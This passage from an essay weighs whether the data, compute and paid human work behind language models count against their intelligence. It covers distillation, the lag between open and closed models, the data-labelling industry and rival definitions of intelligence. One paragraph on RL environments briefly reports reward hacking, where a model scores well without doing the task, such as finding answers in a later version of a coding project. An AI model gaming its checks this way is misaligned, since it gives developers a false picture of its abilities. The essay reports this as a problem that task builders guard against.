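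However, these savings are in computing, not data. DeepSeek's training data more than doubled between V3 and V4-Pro, so this comparison doesn't answer critics whose argument rests on the number of tokens.

### Distillation

Distillation from a stronger model is one way to reach a known capability cheaply. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much it saves, with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 37 billion active parameters, as the teacher and four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as the students. On MATH, a set of competition problems, R1 scored 97.3 per cent, the student with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 83.9. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, the same three models scored 71.5, 62.1 and 33.8. Guessing would score 25, so the smallest student lacked most of its teacher's ability on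 these questions.

Epoch estimates that developers can distil R1 with around 4 billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. But the Qwen models had already been pretrained, and DeepSeek had already paid for R1, so the 4 billion tokens are close to a marginal cost in the sense used in the first section. Adding a skill to a model with a broad base can take relatively few tokens, provided that a better model exists to copy.

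The savings also vary a lot by test. Matching the students' scores without distillation would have taken several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. There is little evidence across a wider range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training recipe and may account for only some of that saving. Epoch guesses that distillation reduces compute several-fold in general and by much more for a narrow skill.

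Distillation has limits besides the student model's size. Distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, particularly on questions that need a lot of factual recall. Imitation alone probably can't produce strong reasoning across many kinds of task, so developers still need reinforcement learning for that.

### Why open models stay close

Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better on Epoch's index. It then averaged the delays. The lag is six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher than the older leader's. A similar study of the period from January 2023 to October 2025 found a lag of three months.

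The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best ones. In October 2026 Epoch put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

Patel, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, takes the four-month lag as evidence that data drives progress. A competitor can send questions to a public model and train on the answers, but it can't extract the training settings, small design improvements and other tricks this way. If those mattered most, he argues, catching up would be harder than it is. There is some evidence that companies do copy models this way on a large scale. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and counted more than 13 million exchanges in MiniMax's case alone. Epoch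 thinks this could have given MiniMax around 100 billion tokens, 25 times what it takes to distil R1.

But methods spread too, although nobody can download them from a public model. Researchers change employers, talk to each other and publish, and sometimes it is enough to know that something can be done. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. So quick imitation would be possible even if methods were the main source of progress.

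Epoch favours the explanation that the lag has stayed roughly constant because the gap in computing has. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. But the computing gap alone can't explain a lag of four months. If capability depended only on training compute, and training compute grew fivefold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing would be about 17 months behind. Distillation and borrowed methods are both plausible reasons for the shorter lag.

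Patel's explanation could be tested when companies keep their strongest models off public services. Distilling those models would become much harder, but methods would still spread through papers and people who change jobs. If he is right that copied data closes most of the gap, the lag should grow.

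## How much human work goes into the models

People contribute to language models in four main ways. Authors wrote the text used in pretraining, nearly always for other purposes and without payment from the developers. Annotators and content moderators label and screen material, often for a few dollars an hour. Raters compare a model's answers, and developers use their choices in post-training. Specialists such as doctors, lawyers and programmers write worked solutions, rubrics and reinforcement learning (RL) environments (simulated tasks with an automatic score).

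### The unpaid authors

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training sets again from nothing. They took 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, so

cost = number of words ÷ (30 × 60) × $3.85,

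or about a fifth of a cent per word. A novel of 70,000 words comes to $150.

They deliberately chose low values. Thirty words a minute is a slow typing speed, but it leaves no time for thought, research or editing. The formula puts the cost of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at about $86,000, while its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing.

Even at these rates, the data would have cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model they studied. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. Their training costs cover hardware and energy, plus staff salaries for a few models. Assuming three quarters of a word per token, the formula gives about $24 billion for V3's data, which is about 4,200 times DeepSeek's own estimate of $5.6 million for the training run.

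V3's training text represents about 6.2 billion hours of typing, or 3.1 million working years of 2,000 hours each. This is an odd measure of labour, because token counts can include repeated passages and text that models wrote, and the formula applies the same rate per word to an advert and a mathematical proof.

People also wrote most of this text for human readers, and would have written it even if language models had never existed. Kandpal and Raffel discuss this objection. A programmer who learns from a blog post and gets promoted doesn't owe the post's author a share of the raise, and some people think the same reasoning applies to a model. Kandpal and Raffel are concerned with fair payment, and found that paying for the data even at the minimum wage would have cost three of ten organisations more than a year's revenue.

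For the argument from cost, the number of training tokens is a better measure of what the model needed than the time people spent writing the text. A student who reads a textbook in a month has studied for a month, however long the author took to write it. The writing time matters more to the claim that the intelligence belongs to the people who produced the data.

### Annotators and moderators

*Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), an article for The Verge, describes how little-known companies earn billions of dollars by supplying AI developers with data. According to the article, the business began with thousands of people labelling pictures of dogs and cats for pennies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an early crowdsourcing site. Scale AI later organised hundreds of thousands of people around the world to label data for self-driving cars, online shops and chatbots.

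Content moderators read or view violent, sexual or otherwise harmful material and label it so that developers can remove it from training data or train a model to recognise it.

There is no reliable public count of the hours either group works on language models. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, says most competitors of Surge AI, a large supplier, pay workers in poorer countries $5 an hour. A million dollars buys 200,000 hours of work at that rate, but only about 10,500 at $95 an hour. Estimates of spending therefore make the amount of low-paid work look much smaller than it is.

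Low pay can also produce poor data. In 2022 Surge relabelled GoEmotions, a Google dataset of Reddit posts sorted by emotion, and judged 30 per cent of the labels severely wrong. Google had sent the posts to workers in India, and a sarcastic remark about cold McDonald's food was labelled as love. Surge had a reason to look for errors because it sells more expensive labels, but that label is hard to defend.

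### Raters

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, needed little paid human work. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to about 33,000. The model also trained on another 31,000 prompts without human labels, using scores from a reward model.

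If each of the 46,000 labelled prompts took half an hour, which is only a guess, the contractors spent 23,000 hours on them, or less than 12 working years.

The effect was large enough that OpenAI's labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. InstructGPT also sometimes followed instructions in languages that were very rare in its post-training data. GPT-3 could already do such tasks with more careful prompting, so the ratings probably did more to make existing abilities easier to use than to add new ones.

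However, ratings are a crude signal. *Feeding the machine* explains that a model can learn to compliment the user's question when the developer wanted it to check facts. Developers still buy ratings, but they now also pay specialists to write down what a good answer contains.

### From a brief to a training signal

A developer that wants its model to give better advice in medical emergencies might send a brief to a supplier such as Mercor, which started in 2023 as an automated staffing agency. The supplier then divides the field into types of task and recruits doctors. At Mercor, candidates have a 20-minute video interview with an AI agent, according to Contrary Research, and those selected go through identity and background checks.

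A doctor then writes a request that a user might make, such as asking what to do about a neighbour who isn't responding, and a rubric for the answer. OpenAI's rubric for a similar question, published in a medical benchmark, gives credit for telling the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and has 16 other criteria. The benchmark is for testing models, but rubrics for training look similar. People who write them told Dzieza and Field that one rubric often takes 10 hours or more.

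Next, someone tries the task on the current model. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, questioned 18 people who build or buy RL environments. Several wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, which the supplier can rule out by having another specialist solve it blind.

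During training, the model writes several answers and a second model marks which criteria each one meets. If four answers meet 6, 9, 11 and 14 of the 19 criteria, and all the criteria count equally, training makes the model more likely to write answers like the two that beat the average of 10. The doctor doesn't have to see any of these answers, and the second model can grade thousands more with the same rubric.

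The people who build the task also have to prevent reward hacking, in which the model scores well without doing what the task was meant to require. In some coding tasks, for instance, a model can find the answer in a later version of the same project. A founder told Barber and Denain that checking for reward hacking takes "many many iterations", so the hours spent writing a rubric are only part of the work.

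*Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* reports that Mercor claims to pay its contractors an average of $95 an hour. At that rate, ten hours of the doctor's time cost $950. If contractors receive 65 per cent of what the developer pays, the developer pays about $1,460, which is within the range of $200 to $2,000 per task that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so the human work in this example would be a little under 40 per cent of the combined cost.

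Tasks that involve using software also need an environment. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. The cost per task may still be modest, because one environment can support hundreds of tasks. SemiAnalysis explains that developers outsource much of this work because copying websites takes a lot of slow, routine programming.

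### What the suppliers take in

Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 per cent came from companies that build general-purpose models. Gross revenue includes the money Mercor passes on to its contractors, which was about two-thirds of the total according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents.

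Many of the figures for this industry are annualised, or calculated by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve. For a growing business, the result can be far above what it earned in any actual year.

| Supplier | Revenue | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | Contrary Research |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 | Contrary Research |
| Mercor | $614 million, gross | first half of 2026 | The Information |
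| Mercor | $2 billion, gross, annualised | June 2026 | 茄子 |
| Handshake | nearly $1 billion, gross, annualised | 2026 | The Information |
| micro1 | $500 million, gross, annualised | August 2026 | Contrary Research |

Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, took in $550 million on the same annualised basis in January, as The Information reported.

Surge discloses little about its finances. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion, but this figure is unconfirmed. Sources disagree even about Scale's 2024 revenue, which SemiAnalysis puts above $1.4 billion.

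Investors and insiders gave Dzieza and Field a rough estimate of more than $10 billion for the whole industry's revenue in 2025, most of it from about five buyers. The figures for the largest suppliers total only roughly $4 billion: about $360 million calculated for Mercor in 2025, Moreau's $1.4 billion for Surge, the $2 billion that Scale reportedly expected and about $300 million for Turing. Scale's figure also includes work unrelated to language models. Smaller suppliers may account for some of the rest, or the industry estimate may be too high.

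Contrary Research estimates a potential market of $35 billion to $70 billion in 2026, but this figure seems much less reliable. The firm assumes that AI companies spend 10 to 20 per cent as much on data as on computing, a ratio from the head of Turing, which sells data. It then applies that ratio to half of the planned investment of five large technology companies, although much of that investment serves customers who don't train models.

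Reports about spending on RL environments vary just as widely. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year across suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Work inside the company may explain part of the gap, and Anthropic may not have spent as much as it discussed. Even $1 billion a year would be only about 8 per cent of Anthropic's annualised spending on computing for training, research and its own use in the first half of 2026.

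### From revenue to hours

If contractors received 65 per cent of Mercor's $614 million in revenue, they earned about $399 million. At an assumed average of $95 an hour, that is 4.2 million hours of work, or 2,100 working years. The estimate depends heavily on the average pay.

| Average pay per hour | Hours (millions) | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| $95 | 4.2 | 2,100 |
| $85 | 4.7 | 2,350 |
| $50 | 8.0 | 4,000 |
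| $30 | 13.3 | 6,650 |

Contrary Research gives Mercor's average rate as $85 in October 2025. The two lower rates are included in case the company's figure overstates average pay per hour worked. This could happen, for instance, if the figure is an average of advertised rates and most of the hours went to lower-paid work.

These hours fell within half a year, so the 2,100 working years are equivalent to about 4,200 people working full time. Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors in late 2025 and paid them over $1.5 million a day, an average of about $50 each, so most of them must have worked little or not at all on a given day. The daily figure probably refers to working days, since $1.5 million a day for 365 days would exceed the $500 million of annualised revenue that Mercor announced in September.

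Applying the same method to the $10 billion estimate for the whole industry gives about 34,000 working years at $95 an hour and 108,000 at $30. Both figures are rough, because they also assume that every supplier pays its workers the same share of revenue as Mercor does. They are still far below the 3.1 million working years it would take to type out DeepSeek-V3's training text.

### Pay and conditions

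Some specialists earn far more than the average. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports rates at Mercor of up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist and $150 for a poet, and an offer of up to $45 for a video editor. Surge's subsidiary Data Annotation advertised $25 to $50 for general work in August 2026, and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance.

High hourly pay doesn't guarantee a steady income. Suppliers treat most of these workers as independent contractors, who have few employment protections and little recourse when a project ends. Workers in California are suing Surge and Scale over pay, and those suing Surge allege that it misclassified employees as contractors. Software engineers whom Mercor had recruited for Scale complained about missed pay, which was one reason Mercor started selling directly to AI developers. AI Productivity mentions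 data labellers who took a 24 per cent pay cut shortly before the holidays.

Business Insider interviewed more than 60 data labellers around the world. According to Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), which summarises the results, the work can pay thousands of dollars a month but is often monotonous and chaotic, and sometimes distressing.

The video editor in Mint's report, Katie Williams, spent about six months captioning clips and rating videos that models had generated. She joked to friends that she was training AI to take her job, and said her co-workers felt much the same but saw few other prospects. Mercor requires contractors to install software that tracks their time. A spokeswoman said the software also stops people from using AI to do the reviewing, which some had been caught doing.

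Contractors also do work that may not be counted in the paid hours. Mercor's applicants can retake the interview up to three times, and some roles require written exercises first. Contractors must then complete an onboarding checklist before they can log any time. The estimate of 4.2 million hours therefore leaves out some of the labour, even if the pay assumption is right.

### Whether AI is replacing this work

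AI models already do a lot of the grading. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model replaces some of the human ratings by comparing answers using a written list of principles. Rubrics also save specialists time. A person who needs five minutes per answer would take 83 hours to grade a thousand attempts at one task. If a specialist instead spends ten hours writing a rubric, a second model can use it to grade all thousand.

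Developers also collect models' successful attempts in RL environments and use them as demonstrations in later training. People don't have to write these demonstrations, but they still have to build the tasks and make sure the scores are trustworthy.

Progress on automatically built environments is less clear. One researcher told Barber and Denain that people often use AI to produce copies of websites that are too buggy to be useful. A poor task can waste thousands of dollars of computing in training, even if it cost almost nothing to make. Several interviewees thought that quality control was harder to scale up than recruitment. Part of the difficulty is making sure that contractors aren't secretly using language models, so some of the work that developers buy as human may have been done by a model.

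Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. "Salaries" probably covers only the company's own employees, so it may still spend more on contractors than on AI.

Total demand for human work is still rising. Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, told Dzieza and Field that developers keep buying the older kinds of data alongside the new ones. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said that better models should need less human data if the developers' hopes were right, but spending has gone up.

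However, higher spending doesn't mean that each model takes more labour. There are more buyers than before, and Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor hopes to add Chinese developers as customers. Spending also rises when developers replace general workers with specialists who charge several times as much per hour. But suppliers' revenue can also understate the labour, because it excludes the growing amount of work that developers do with their own staff. Suppliers also sell some tasks to several developers, so the same hours can go into more than one model.

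The best available comparison for a single model still suggests a large increase. People in the data industry told Dzieza and Field that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, or 500 working years. That is more than 40 times the guess of 23,000 hours for InstructGPT. The sources have an interest in making demand look strong, but even a tenth as many rubrics would take over four times as long as InstructGPT's labels.

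The newer models also do far more than InstructGPT could, so this comparison can't show whether reaching a fixed level of skill now takes more or less labour. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time, and move on to harder ones. The total human work can therefore keep growing even if each skill takes less of it.

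## Whether intelligence means skill or efficient learning

The amount of data, compute and human labour used to train a model counts against its intelligence only if intelligence is at least partly the ability to learn efficiently. If intelligence is just the ability to do things well, it doesn't matter how much of these the model needed.

Patel says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that one definition of intelligence is sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to become competent in a field. *AI Learning Efficiency* argues that the capacity to learn is an important part of intelligence, so a system that learns poorly can only be narrowly intelligent, however impressive its particular abilities are.

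### How developers buy skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) develops in detail the view that intelligence means efficient learning. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in it that developers can bring a system to any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or by supplying unlimited training data, and that the system may still be unable to cope with anything new.

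In the 1970s many researchers thought that chess drew on the full range of human thought, so they expected to learn how people think by building a machine that played it well. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which had its knowledge built in, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through possible moves. Its builders had learned how to make a chess computer, but neither the machine nor their methods carried over to anything except similar board games.

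OpenAI Five got its skill at the video game Dota 2 from data, practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It beat top players, but only in a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet also explains why skill is easily mistaken for intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would also serve for many other things. Skill is therefore good evidence of intelligence in people, but not in a machine that may have acquired the skill in some other way. If an engineer works out how to solve a type of IQ puzzle and writes the solution into a program, the program will do well on that type of puzzle, but Chollet considers it no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written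 on it.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks, with more weight on those that people value. In symbols, for a system that has to reach a set level of skill,

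I = average over tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)].

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value of reaching it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such courses, so a system that only sometimes learns the task gets a lower score.

The other three quantities depend on algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Here, "the solution" means the shortest program that solves the task. P is the fraction of the solution that the system's starting state already supplies. E is the total relevant information about the solution that the system receives during training, counting at each step only what is new to the system. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the fraction of the solution still missing given both the starting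 system and the shortest program that handles all the training cases perfectly.

Chollet uses points on a line to show that the shortest program that fits past cases can generalise poorly to new ones. A learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" is very short and fits both, but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right.

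To see how the formula accounts for training, suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and end up equally good at one task. Their starting knowledge supplies a tenth of the solution, the training material can supply half, and the remaining 0.4 is the generalisation difficulty. Both systems are certain to succeed, and ω and θ each equal 1.

System A learns the material in one pass. Its experience is 0.5, so its score is 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. System B needs a hundred passes to learn the same material. The information is still new to it on each pass, so its experience is 50 and its score is 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 50), or about 0.008. A test of skill would rank the two as equals, but on Chollet's measure A is more than 80 times as intelligent.

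If a developer writes the whole solution into a program, the program has priors of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0, so it scores zero for intelligence however well it performs.

### What the formula counts for a language model

Nobody can calculate this score for a real language model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task. But the formula still shows which inputs would matter if Chollet is right, and they differ from the ones people usually quote.

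E differs from the number of training tokens because it counts only text that is relevant to the task and that the system has not already absorbed. Very few of Qwen 3's 36 trillion tokens are relevant to drafting a lease, for example, and the rest add nothing to E for that task. Repeated text counts only if the learner needed the repetition, as System B did. Chollet's measure therefore penalises a language model for learning slowly, but not for being trained on a wide range of text.

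The formula also has no term for computing power or money. Chollet discusses efficiency in computation, time and energy separately. A $500 million training run lowers a model's score only if the model also needed more information. Human labour likewise affects the score only through the information it provides, so a rubric that took a doctor ten hours to write counts the same as if she had written it in ten minutes.

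What counts as the learner is less clear. In one of Chollet's illustrations, the procedure that creates and trains a neural network is the "intelligent system", while the finished network is only a "skill program", a fixed record of what the system had learned about a task. On that reading, criticism of the resources used in pretraining applies to the training procedure, not to the model that people talk to.

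Chollet adds that his framework could be extended to systems that carry what they learn from task to task. A trained model facing a new task could then count as the learner, and everything it learned in pretraining would become part of its priors. E has no upper limit, but P can't exceed 1. If System B moves on to a related task after its hundred passes, the knowledge it brings adds at most 1 to the denominator, just as it would if B had learned everything at the first attempt, so its slow start no longer affects the result.

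The formula therefore supports the argument from cost when the learner is the training procedure starting from random parameters. When the learner is the trained model, the result depends on how well the model handles new tasks. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes even the largest generative models as inherently poor at adaptation, and in-context learning as the retrieval of functions the model has already stored. Experiments can test that claim, and Chollet designed ARC, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, for this purpose. Its latest version is ARC-AGI-3.

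Anyone who relies on Chollet's definition also has to accept two limits he set on it. He presented it as a useful guide for research, not as the "one true" definition. He also thinks that general intelligence is a matter of degree. A system that learns inefficiently is less intelligent on his account, but his formula doesn't include the cut-off that the argument from cost needs for its conclusion, below which a system has no general intelligence at all.

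### Definitions that leave out the cost of training

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a very different measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had boiled down about 70 earlier definitions to one idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, μ is an environment and the sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale where the most it could collect is 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million, so success in simple environments counts for much more.

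Learning speed still affects the score, because the agent collects rewards from the first moment and doesn't know which environment it is in. In a ten-round game where an agent earns 0.1 per round once it knows the trick, an agent that works it out during the first round collects 0.9, and one that needs five rounds collects 0.5. But an agent whose developers had trained it on the same game for a century beforehand would collect the full 1.0. The measure rewards quick learning during the test but does not count the resources used to prepare the agent. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that would need unlimited computing power.

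The measure is hard to use. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is only asymptotically computable, so a computer can keep getting closer to its value but never finish calculating it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, to justify their formula.

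Chollet objects to measuring every kind of mind on one absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A person who can run, swim and climb mountains is still fit even though their body would be useless on Venus. He believes human intellect is specialised in much the same way and that tests of AI should use human tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading psychological model of how human abilities are related, and gave each a weight of 10 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, though newer models have since replaced both.

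GPT-5 scored full marks on two of the ten abilities and zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls this profile "jagged" and points out that the definition requires parity with a well-educated adult across the whole profile. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would therefore score 90 per cent and still not meet the definition.

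Hendrycks and his colleagues take a middle position between defining intelligence as skill and defining it as efficient learning. They include learning among the abilities that make up general intelligence, so a model that can't retain anything new loses marks. But they score what the finished model can do, so its score doesn't depend on whether its developers used one trillion tokens or a hundred trillion.

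### The chess master

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) also judge intelligence by performance in their *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* According to Johnson, they look for strong performance in each of many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They sort the evidence into levels. At the lowest, a system can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in olympiads and solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and at the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the leading models have reached the expert level, and that requiring more would exclude nearly every human.

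They reply that a difference in learning efficiency "does not necessarily mean a different level of intelligence", in a passage that the philosopher Elisa Freschi quotes at Daily Nous. They point to their two chess masters, who became equally good although one took ten years and the other took one.

The two masters would be evenly matched at chess, as the example says, but the objection was about intelligence. If people had to bet on which master would learn Go or contract law faster, most would surely pick the one who needed only a year to master chess. They would be treating speed of learning as evidence of something that chess strength alone doesn't show.

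Years of practice are also a poor measure of learning efficiency. Someone who plays for 200 hours a year over ten years has practised as much as someone who plays for 2,000 hours in one year. The player who took ten years to become a master is a less efficient learner only if he needed more games or teaching.

The example seems persuasive partly because both masters are human. Deep Blue would beat either of them, and nobody concludes that it is more intelligent. Chen and his colleagues agree that narrow skill is not enough, since they deny that a pocket calculator has general intelligence even though it calculates better than any person. By their own standard, then, the two masters are intelligent because of everything they can do besides chess, which the example doesn't mention.

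The example does show something more modest, that a tenfold difference in learning speed doesn't make the slower person unintelligent. Chen's group want to know whether the models are generally intelligent, while Chollet wants to know how intelligent they are. Both masters can be generally intelligent even if one is more so. But it would be rash to extend this conclusion from a tenfold difference between two people to a difference of many thousandfold between a person and a machine.

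Their definition raises a further difficulty because it starts from the common idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. People can learn an unfamiliar job after a few demonstrations. If that is a cognitive task, efficient learning is part of what they are testing for, regardless of their argument about chess. They could treat it as one of the few exceptions that "almost all" allows, but it seems too important for that.

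Other readers have also complained that Chen's group shifts its standard for general intelligence. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, is puzzled that the group defines general intelligence by human tasks, then accuses critics of anthropocentric bias when they insist on some of those tasks. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the group slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and suggests that the whole question may be badly posed.

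A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) proposes asking whether a machine performs as well as a human while using the same amount of energy and space. The commenter compares current practice to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight. But the proposed test mostly measures hardware. If a company moved a model to chips that used half the electricity, the model would give the same answers, and it would be strange to call it more intelligent.

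There is a better case for counting how fast a system answers as part of intelligence. Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher at Daily Nous, takes Alan Turing to see intelligence as behaviour that suits a range of circumstances, and suggests that speed is presumably part of suiting them. For example, a correct warning is not much use after the accident. But this is about how fast a system acts once it has learned something, and language models are not slow at that.

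### The history of a system as evidence

Tim Maudlin replies to Chen's group that a system's history is evidence about what its performance means. His argument doesn't depend on defining intelligence as efficient learning. In his example, shoppers can usually tell at a glance that fruit in a grocery shop grew on a plant. A glance would no longer be enough if they knew that many people had spent a long time making things that only look like fruit, and that some might be on the shelf.

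Maudlin does not restrict intelligence to humans. He thinks inferring intelligence from behaviour would be much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as people did. When another reader asked whether a machine could ever perform so well that he would call it intelligent from its output alone, he said no, because an enormous look-up table could produce the same output.

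His argument makes the size of the training set relevant in a way that Chen's reply about efficiency doesn't address. Suppose a system capable of general reasoning would pass a certain exam 90 per cent of the time. A system that had only stored many answers would also pass 90 per cent of the time if the questions were in its training data, so a pass wouldn't help distinguish the two. If the questions were new and the system with stored answers would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass would be nine times as likely from the reasoner. The more text a model has trained on, the harder it is to be sure that a question is new, so a good exam result is weaker evidence of general reasoning for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens than for a student who has read a few hundred books.

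This is a reason to give test results less weight, and how much less depends on whether the training data contained the answers. The price of the chips and the number of failed experiments do not affect that. One way to make the results more reliable is to write new questions.

Freschi goes further than Maudlin. She thinks the easiest explanation for the disparity in data is that a baby recognises a pattern, while a language model learns through sheer quantity. David Duffy, replying to her, accepts that children learn from much sparser data but asks whether this makes the two processes incommensurable. Joshua Harris answers that the difference in data is at least strong evidence that they are.

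Harris may well be right that the processes differ, but a different process could still be intelligent. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, admits to Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. That ignorance is a problem for his own side, because it leaves room for doubt about what produces the performance, and equally for Maudlin, whose case rests partly on what people know about how the machines work. Evidence from inside a model should count for more than a guess based on how much data went into it.

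### Doing well on tests and coping with novelty

In a separate reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen's group of confusing success on benchmarks with general intelligence. The paper expands a response they published in *Nature*. Benchmarks test particular abilities under controlled conditions, and developers now often train on the benchmarks themselves or on synthetic data that closely resembles them. In medical studies the paper cites, models became unstable when the cases changed slightly. They also still gave accurate answers when key information was missing, which suggests that they were not relying on it.

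They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could do the same with pictures they had never seen. Nobody took this as proof that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent comparison, language models and people often agreed on the reliability of news sources but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a firm classification.

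The medical and news results weaken the case made by Chen's group more than the pigeon experiment does. A model that stays confident when the evidence is poor is making a visible mistake, which counts against it even if intelligence is judged entirely by performance. The pigeon experiment shows that success on one task doesn't guarantee success on others, but Chen's group can accept that because their case rests on success across many fields. They still need more than a long list of benchmark scores to show that this success continues when the questions stop resembling the tests.

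Quattrociocchi and his colleagues weaken their own case by appealing to Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of general intelligence. That definition supports their demand for success in a wide range of environments, but not their complaint about underlying processes. An agent's score depends only on the rewards it collects, so two agents that behave identically get the same score whatever goes on inside them.

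Their objection also has little to do with cost. They would reject a model with the same brittleness even if it had been trained on a single shelf of books, and they would have no grounds to complain about the generality of a very expensive model that handled new situations reliably. They therefore have to show that a model fails, and can't just point to what it cost to train.

### A slow start and a slow learner

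An imaginary person who learns everything slowly makes the two sides easier to compare than the chess masters do. Suppose a woman takes 200 years to become as competent all round as a well-educated 25-year-old. She can now hold a conversation, follow an argument and solve unfamiliar problems as well as anyone.

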